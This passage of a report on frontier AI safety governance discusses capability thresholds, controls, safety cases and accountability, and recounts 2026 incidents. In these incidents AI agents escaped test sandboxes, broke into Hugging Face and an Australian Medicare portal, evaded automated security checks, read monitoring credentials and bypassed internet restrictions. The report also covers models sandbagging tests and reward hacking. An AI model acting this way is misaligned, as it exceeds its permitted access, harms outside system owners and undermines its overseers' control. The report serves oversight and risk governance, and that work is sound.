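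Counting expectations lets a company add safeguards earlier, because test scores only show how fast research was going when the current models were in development. If expectations didn't count, Anthropic, with an estimate of 1.9, could have argued for months about whether it had reached 2. But an outsider cannot check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Zinner notes that the filing gives no details of the future models or of how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when.

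### What happened next

Reaching the threshold did not stop any work. Anthropic's policy attaches these measures to the threshold: ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development that AI searches for threats, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, better testing of its safeguards, and published risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company does not promise to follow those on its own.

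Some of the measures were already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. On 6 October it finished building an automated system for finding ways round its filters against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The system was meant to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. This target is a real key control indicator because the company can compare the two sets of results. However, it measures how well Anthropic searches for flaws, and a better search may reveal that the filters have more flaws than anyone thought.

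The November filing added little to the list. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy and on new security measures.

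It was also unclear which model the declaration applied to. The policy calls a model "highly capable" once it crosses this threshold, and some further commitments apply only to such models. Yet the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, concluded that Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold. The company had therefore declared the threshold crossed when, by its own account, none of its released models had met it. A threshold based on a company's rate of progress is hard to combine with duties that apply to individual models.

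### Do thresholds measure danger?

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument. Catastrophic risk cannot be observed, so a company infers it from test results and other signs. A framework is valid if it measures the risk it is meant to, and reliable if different people using it get the same answer. Kasirzadeh identified six problems in the first version of Anthropic's policy, and most of them also affect the 2026 versions.

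Two of the problems concern what the company measures. The policy defined a catastrophe as something that one AI model directly caused, which left out harm from several models together and harm that AI only helped to bring about. A criminal could use one model to write malware and another to write the emails that spread it, even if each had passed its tests. Anthropic has since dealt with part of this, and its threshold for misaligned systems now covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, even if the system does not cause it directly. The thresholds still mostly concern one developer's models, however, and tests of those models cannot show what criminals could do by combining them with another developer's.

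Kasirzadeh also criticised safety levels that are described in open-ended terms and numerical thresholds that are not rigorously justified. Anthropic no longer defines future levels by lists of controls and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which is more flexible but even more open-ended. Its threshold of a doubled rate of progress also lacks a rigorous justification. The 73% in the cybercrime example follows from a tolerance, but the policy does not connect a doubled rate to any probability of harm. Safety work might already fail to keep up at a factor of 1.5, or it might still manage at a factor of three.

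Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend on the indicator chosen. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR regarded this as very weak evidence. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of the company's research work in which AI does most of a task from a general instruction rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures could be roughly right even if the company's overall progress only doubled, because faster coding doesn't help much if researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

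### What a test can rule out

Kasirzadeh's fifth problem is that red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously, is a weak check. A test shows only what a model did for one group of testers with limited time. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low, but this kind of error makes a model look safer than it is.

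A model that recognises a test could make the error much larger. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI includes a basic form of this ability in its lowest tier for loss of control, where a model can tell when prompted that it is being tested, and may underperform when told to. Suppose the invented cybercrime model underperformed in its tests, so the developer expected a success rate of 8% when the real rate was 12%. Safeguards designed to remove 73% of the added loss would leave about $280 million a year, nearly twice the tolerance.

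This problem is worst for loss of control, because the ability being tested for also helps a model to avoid detection. A model could do poorly on a deception test because it cannot deceive its testers, or because it is hiding its ability from them. Google can assess automated research more easily because it expects to put as much effort into AI research as anyone else, so it can look at how much its models have sped up its own work as well as at test scores.

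Even when results are honest, OpenAI says that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model that cannot solve textbook virology problems is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, but one that solves them all may still be unable to help with the practical laboratory work. Such tests therefore become less informative as models improve. In February Anthropic still judged that its model was below the automated-research threshold, but it was finding this increasingly hard to establish with confidence.

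OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum measure of what the model can do, since users may later get more out of it. A low score therefore rules out a dangerous ability only if the testers have tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

The last problem Kasirzadeh raises is who is accountable when a company wrongly places a model below a threshold. The company does most of the measuring, and it can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in February 2026, and revised the replacement in April and July. The April revision clarified that a doubling referred to the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. The July revision excluded cases where AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed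 it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before.

There were good reasons for both changes. The danger is runaway progress, which does not follow simply from engineers writing code faster. Anthropic recorded the changes publicly and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But both revisions also ruled out readings under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner, and the July version took effect one week before the date on which METR thought a crossing was plausible. Anthropic's declaration in November is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. Still, a threshold constrains a company much less if the company can redefine it while its models are approaching it.

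An outside reviewer is a partial remedy. METR's staff could see the private figures and publicly disagree with how the company had presented them. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed, based on a reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic made its own declaration within days, but on different grounds.

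### Safety margins and the benefit of the doubt

Developers do not have to measure danger precisely if they leave enough room for error. In the cybercrime example, a cautious developer could plan for twice the estimated added loss, or $1,120 million. Its safeguards would then have to remove 87% of the added loss instead of 73%. Safeguards that strong would also be enough if the model had performed below its ability in tests and its real success rate was 12%.

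A company can also build a margin into its capability thresholds. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give itself time to respond before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. But if a model sets off an alert and still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. This could be a sensible correction to a test that was too easy, or a way to use up the margin gradually, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

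Nobody knows how large a margin should be. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it had tested and the level of concern. A year later, the company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It then dropped the number, saying that the science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer a model needed. The company was honest about this uncertainty, but uncertainty about the right margin is usually a reason to make it larger.

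The other reply is to change what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had, even without direct evidence. A weak test then leads to stronger safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to improve the test. Anthropic did something similar but more limited after finding its February assessment too subjective. It wrote a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, while maintaining that the model was below the threshold.

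This approach makes a threshold much harder to evade, but the threshold becomes less informative over time. Once models do well on every test that could have ruled out a danger, every new model counts as having crossed it, and the developer has to rely entirely on its safeguards. A developer must also be willing to admit doubt when doing so is expensive. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not reached its threshold by 15 July, but neither organisation could rule it out. If Anthropic had treated this doubt as OpenAI has sometimes treated such doubt, it would have counted the threshold as crossed nearly four months before it announced the crossing.

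## Which controls are attached to AI systems, and have they held?

Developers usually promise to strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold, but many of these promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether staff have kept them. A safeguard becomes a control once its description specifies the action, the system it applies to, when it happens, who is responsible, what evidence it leaves, and what happens if it fails.

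### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the fictional developer that runs hacking tests has promised to "monitor agents closely during testing and intervene where appropriate". It could hardly break this promise, because any amount of attention might count as close and any decision as appropriate. The table shows the promise rewritten as a control.

| Part of the control | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | A monitoring program reads everything the agents do and raises an alarm if one contacts a computer outside the test |
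| System | Every model in a hacking test, including unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards |
| Moment | From the start of the test until the last agent has stopped |
| Person | The engineer on call, who must stop the test within five minutes of an alarm and needs nobody's permission |
| Evidence | A log of alarms and responses that neither agents nor engineers can edit, and the results of regular drills |
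| Failure | The test stops by itself if the monitor crashes or the engineer does not respond within five minutes |

If the developer had written "released models" in the second row, the control would miss the new models most likely to surprise the testers. If it had left the last row blank, a crashed monitor would look the same as one that had found nothing. This control is fail-closed, the engineering term for a control whose own failure stops the activity.

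In the drills, engineers stage harmless escapes and count how many the monitor catches, which gives them a key control indicator. A monitor that missed one escape in ten would have only about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹), so catching all 29 is fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below one in ten. But this is evidence only about escapes like the staged ones, and a real agent may find a route the engineers did not think of.

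### What the published lists contain

Developers have many suggested measures to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) gathers 831 from 13 documents, including government guidance, a draft of the EU's code of practice and a California bill. It sorts all but 16 of the measures into four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example for a hacking test |
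|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Structures and policies for human decisions | A committee approves any test of a model without safeguards |
| Technical and security | Engineering that secures systems and constrains models | The test network has no connection to the internet |
| Operational process | Testing, deployment, monitoring and incident handling | An engineer on call responds to alarms |
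| Transparency and accountability | Disclosure and outside checks | The developer warns the owner of any system that an agent enters |

Operational measures are the most common, with 295 entries, and appear in all 13 documents. Two of the 23 subcategories, testing and auditing (127) and risk management (125), account for 30% of all entries. Measures for aligning models with human goals and values are rare, which the researchers found striking given their importance for catastrophic risk. The counts reflect what the documents discuss, not what works or what companies do.

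Most of the entries would need substantial work before anyone could audit them. Many do not specify which risk they address, which matters because a measure against false information will do little about a model with dangerous abilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the term "risk management" has become so broad that an organisation could do almost anything about AI and believe it was managing risk. A list of actions tends to include what an outsider can observe. It is harder to record whether junior staff feel able to stop an expensive test, although a control like the one above depends on it.

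*The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) announces the Cloud Security Alliance's attempt to do this for the gravest risks. The alliance already has a set of AI controls and a public registry where organisations can document how they manage AI risk. The annex will identify the existing controls that are relevant to catastrophic risks, add others where there are gaps, and specify the evidence and tests that an independent assessor needs. An assessor might check that an agent cannot bypass human approval, or that a shutdown mechanism still works under pressure. The evidence would include logs, the results of simulated attacks and records of incident drills.

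The project is at an early stage. Its timetable set aside June to September 2026 for writing scenarios and controls, and October to December for working out how to test them. The first trial assessments of AI companies and their customers using the annex are due in the first half of 2027, and public registry entries in the second half.

An assessor who confirms that every control works as described still will not know how much risk remains, because that depends on what the controls miss and whether they miss the same things.

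### Layers that fail together

Developers seldom rely on one control. Somebody who wants a model's help with a weapon may have to get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a check on the user's account. Suppose each of these three layers misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of the requests get past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

To confirm this figure directly, testers would need about 3,000 staged attacks without a single success, which would make them 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 gets through. Multiplying the results of much smaller tests takes far less work, but it is valid only if the layers are independent.

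Now suppose that 5% of the time something defeats all three layers at once, and that they fail independently the rest of the time:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

About 5.1% of the requests now get through, 51 times as many as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, like the loss of the power supply that the two cooling pumps shared. Improving each layer hardly helps, because the total would fall only to about 5.0% if each missed 5% instead of 10%. A fourth layer that also missed 10%, but that the shared cause could not affect, would reduce the total to about 0.5%. A developer with money for one more safeguard should therefore choose the one least likely to fail from the same causes as the others, even if it is no better than they are.

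In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes how a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can guard against misuse by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations and watching for suspicious users. He thinks these layers together make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. But publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removes nearly every layer at once, because anyone can then run the model without monitoring or account checks and can cheaply retrain it not to refuse.

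### One sandbox at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models also lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky actions. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026) that the company did not by default monitor models under evaluation the way it monitored agents doing ordinary internal work (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

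Confidence in the sandbox was thus a common cause of the other layers being absent, so the arrangement was only about as strong as the sandbox. If every layer missed 10%, the chance of failure would have been closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear power plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment kept a connection to an internal service for downloading software.

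OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table combines dates from Metz and Stone's article, Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission | It did not prevent further escapes |
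| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | See below |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Citing people familiar with the investigation, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. By either account, Hugging Face did not hear from OpenAI until nine days after OpenAI's agents began the intrusion.

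The June alarm is the most instructive part of the timeline. OpenAI had a working monitor and a person who responded to its alarm, which is more than many vague promises would deliver, but that person could let the test continue. The invented control above removes that choice. However, false alarms would also stop tests, and staff at a company that runs many tests at once would be under pressure to loosen the control.

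The models' abilities were already known. The research group Epoch AI concluded that independent tests had already shown that frontier models without safeguards could find and exploit flaws in real software, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI was running the test to measure this ability, but it had not matched its containment to the danger it measured.

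Two other findings show how easily layers of control become dependent on one another. The agents got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, which Sabin reports included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to use such credentials to interfere with monitoring. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods. That would weaken the models' own restraint, which is the layer that remains when all the external ones have failed.

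OpenAI has since paused some work on its models, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that it began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Dangerous actions by a model now automatically page researchers and security engineers. The extra safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that development needs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

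OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity to its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it has to catch, and the replayed agents could not react to it.

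### A misconfigured test at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between 30 July and 9 September 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's assumption about its own set-up was wrong, and the models did not have to defeat a sandbox. The invented register entry describes almost the same accident, and its automatic check is a low-effort control against it.

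Telling the models that nothing was real made the error worse. A model that believes it is attacking a simulation has less reason to hold back, so the same false belief could undermine both the test's isolation and the model's own caution. Anthropic still judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the targets were real, though it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

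The company disclosed the first of these cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Meta and Google have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems, so the weakness is not specific to one company's engineering.

### Three months to tell Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer". The failed assumption was that an agent with an ordinary research task would stop when refused access. Because the evaluation was not a hacking test, a control that applied only to such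 tests would not have covered the breach.

The agent accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The delay caused more anger than the damage did. OpenAI told the government that it had spotted the activity in August, during a review for misbehaviour by its models. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The government learned of the breach between 10 and 15 weeks after it happened, and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

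A company can reasonably check the facts before reporting that its own product breached a system, but the system's owner can also check them, and can fix the vulnerability in the meantime. A notification control would set a deadline that starts with the first credible sign of a breach, name the person responsible for notifying the owner, and require a reply from someone at the affected organisation, because sending an email to a public mailbox doesn't show that anyone has read it.

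Australia's own controls also failed at first. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would examine why. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays and worries in Canberra as well. The government has set up a task force to investigate the breach, check whether its network security is adequate against AI agents, and consider whether anyone broke the law.

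### Different layers for research, internal use and release

On 18 November OpenAI published the arrangement that grew out of these failures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and explains how the company changes how much it relies on each as a model moves from research to release. The protections include alignment (training a model to act as people intend), sandboxing, monitoring, and system-level controls (which restrict what a model can do regardless of its training).

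| Stage | What happens | Where OpenAI puts most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring, because the model's alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal use | Employees use models for practical work | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, because the models need wider access |
| Release | People and organisations outside the company use models | Alignment and system-level controls, because access is broader still |

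A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, adds that the main concerns during internal use are models that bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to the wrong place. The models employees use may have access to company code and messages, so the sandbox offers less protection there than in research.

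The design accounts for common-cause failures. Sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier around the whole computing cluster separate research models from the internet, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a better test than one by human engineers alone, because it uses the abilities that the containment has to withstand. OpenAI now also monitors all evaluations of its frontier models, according to Business Today. This closes the gap that had left those evaluations exposed in July.

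Monitoring still depends partly on the model being monitored. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, and they become less useful if the model does not write down what it intends. During training, OpenAI measures how well a model's reasoning reveals its intentions, which it calls monitorability. It also uses probes that look for patterns in the model's internal activity, so monitoring does not rely entirely on what the model writes. But other AI models do much of the reviewing, and those with similar training to the model they review could share its blind spots.

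Outsiders will be able to test some of these controls. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

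### Safety cases and the permission to continue

Companies increasingly want a safety case before they decide whether the layers are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

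A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. The invented developer might claim that its next round of hacking tests will not harm anyone outside the company. It would support this with three narrower claims: the agents cannot reach the internet, the monitor will notice within minutes if they do, and the engineer will stop the test before the agents cause harm. The evidence would be network checks, drill results and response times. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the tests feel safe.

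Google requires a safety case once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. The company may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. If incidents or monitoring after release materially change the safety case, it goes back to the reviewers. The same procedure applies to high-risk internal uses of models that reach a critical level in AI research.

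However, most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, at stages for which Google seldom requires this approval. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that the practices for managing them have not kept up.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for the argument to be made earlier, in structured safety documents written before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers cannot predict as they can an aircraft's. Its guidelines include several proper controls, such as tamper-proof records of agents' actions,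 an alert to a person on call and an automatic pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

Eight days before OpenAI published these guidelines, one of its safety cases failed. The company had argued that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if one did. On 20 September, an agent with a search task got round the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this and raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person reviewed it three minutes later. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alarm, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training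 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The safety case was wrong but still useful, because it recorded what OpenAI was relying on and so let the company see that the failure undermined other training runs too. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, abandoned the training run of the model involved, and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It has also built a central system called Control Room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* describes it as fail-closed, meaning that outputs stop by default if Control Room breaks down. Control Room addresses the problem from September, when the stop did not work, but not the one from July, when nobody decided to stop, because a person or system still has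 to give the order.

### From break-ins to catastrophes

The incidents are good evidence about whether ordinary controls hold. Companies with large security budgets left tests connected to the internet, failed to act on an alarm and took weeks to warn a government. These are familiar organisational failures, and a developer that cannot prevent them has little basis for claiming it can manage harder ones. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

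The 80 incidents are much poorer evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. If they were independent trials with the same small chance of ending in disaster, the fact that none did would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance from zero to about 3.7% per incident. The upper figure would mean about three disasters in the next 80 incidents. But they are not such trials, because the count includes only incidents that somebody found, and most of a company's tests do not put a hospital or a power grid within an agent's reach.

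The agents' aims also matter, because a model that set out to deceive its developer might set off no alarm for anyone to misjudge. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to models that were trying to do well in a test. Metz and Stone report that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks but seemed to put less effort into hiding from people. No agent in these cases was helping a person to make a biological weapon, so the filters against that threat were not tested.

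The other difference is the time available to respond. Hugging Face could contain the intrusion and repair its systems even though OpenAI did not contact it for nine days, and Australia could begin an investigation three months late. Nobody could recall a released pathogen after nine days. Controls on irreversible harms have to work before the harm occurs, so a developer cannot count on being able to learn from the first failure the way OpenAI did in July.

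## Who answers for a risk inside a company and along the supply chain?

Several decisions at OpenAI combined to cause the break-in at Hugging Face. Some staff had switched off safeguards, others had designed the sandbox or the training, and the on-call staff who saw the June alarm let the test continue. Everyone involved could plausibly say that the harm also depended on other people's decisions.

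The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where a policy passes through so many officials that none of them seems to be its author. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed and whether anything, such as ignorance or compulsion, excused it. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and that blaming the whole organisation gives no individual a reason to act differently. He also thought "somebody else would have done it anyway" was a poor excuse, and AI developers now make a similar argument about their rivals.

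Investigators can ask Thompson's questions after a harm, but to prevent harm, a company has to decide beforehand who owns each risk and who checks the owner's work.

### Three lines of defence

The usual remedy, common in banking, is to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies this to AI companies. The first line is the research and product teams, which build the models and own the risks. The second is a group of risk and compliance specialists who advise those teams and challenge their judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors rather than to executives.

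Suppose the invented developer's head of security testing, who owns the risk that an agent breaks into a real network, is under pressure to finish a model and schedules ten times as many tests without updating the register entry. A risk specialist would notice that the risk was now ten times the recorded figure, and an auditor sampling the logs might discover that some tests had skipped the automatic check. Neither is likely to speak up if the head of testing sets their pay.

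Schuett argued that the three lines model helps companies find risks that nobody covers and helps boards oversee management. But many banks had some version of it before the 2008 financial crisis and took ruinous risks anyway. Extra lines can also make people careless if they rely on the next line to catch mistakes.

Internal audit could still find faults that the people who work with a system every day no longer notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that document, reports that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. An auditor who tested the filters every quarter might have found the gap months earlier.

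### Twelve frameworks, graded

Few developers describe all these roles in public. In December 2025, SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. Saying that the company "may" do something scored lower than saying that it will.

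Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the four equally weighted parts of the grade. The "best of all" column shows the score a company would get by copying the strongest practice on every criterion.

| Part of the grade | Median | Highest score | Best of all | A common weakness |
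|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | No company scored above 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | No company stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | The median for measures against loss of control was 6% |
| Governing risks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit |

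Governance has the widest gap between median practice and the best available practice. A company could assemble a fairly complete governance structure from its peers' documents. Microsoft assigns risks to named senior roles, G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has an executive risk officer, and OpenAI has a standing advisory group and a board committee. Developers can copy these arrangements without a scientific advance, which a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe might require.

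The grades measure what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. The ranking depends heavily on what the graders count. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The low marks for whole subjects, such as internal audit, are more reliable than the ranking. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI graded.

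### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report in advance only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, meaning that the company is relying on a comparison with the dangers that rivals' models already pose. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, since any company could argue that its rivals are no safer. But Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the comparison plays a major role, and the executives whom the rule constrains also approve the report that contains the comparison.

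The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties span the three lines. The officer approves decisions about models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. SaferAI could not tell whether the job belonged to the first line or the second. The current officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of Anthropic's founders, which probably gives him more power to stop a release than an outside hire would have, but less independence from the company's commercial interests.

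Anthropic has some safeguards. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must also go to a board member. Until July 2026 everyone with ordinary clearance received the full risk report. Most of them now get a lightly redacted version, partly because the company has grown, but at least 200 employees receive the full report. Anthropic also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. The firm could confirm that the right people had approved a report without assessing whether the approval was justified.

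OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and can do so without the group. The board can reverse their decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions. OpenAI therefore has a clearer way to overrule its executives than Anthropic has, although a committee that steps in after a decision has to act quickly if a release is imminent.

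OpenAI assigns responsibility to regulators differently, by legal entity. It says that OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's own board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain in its Frontier Governance Framework whether that board could block a European release that OpenAI's leadership had approved. If it could not, the Irish company would be answerable to European regulators for a decision it did not control.

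Google has published the least about who answers for risk. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils, but version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a governance section, which a GovAI researcher examines in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In that section, Google states that it has divided up responsibility and has procedures for escalating concerns, but it does not say who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google may well have clear internal rules, but outsiders could not tell whether it had followed them.

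| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise the policy gives them no veto | A redacted risk report every three to six months, with a notice of each redaction |
| OpenAI | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board | Test results for major releases; important changes to the governance framework within 30 days |
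| Google | An unnamed "governance function" | Not specified | The framework and its thresholds, with no promise of regular risk reports |

These rules mostly cover senior staff's decisions about a whole model, but the June alarm at OpenAI went to on-call staff, who had to decide about one test. A company with an excellent release procedure can still leave its most urgent decisions to whoever is on duty.

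### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts used to test a model shortly before its release, after the company had trained it and begun using it internally. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and habits, which an outsider cannot examine by questioning a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

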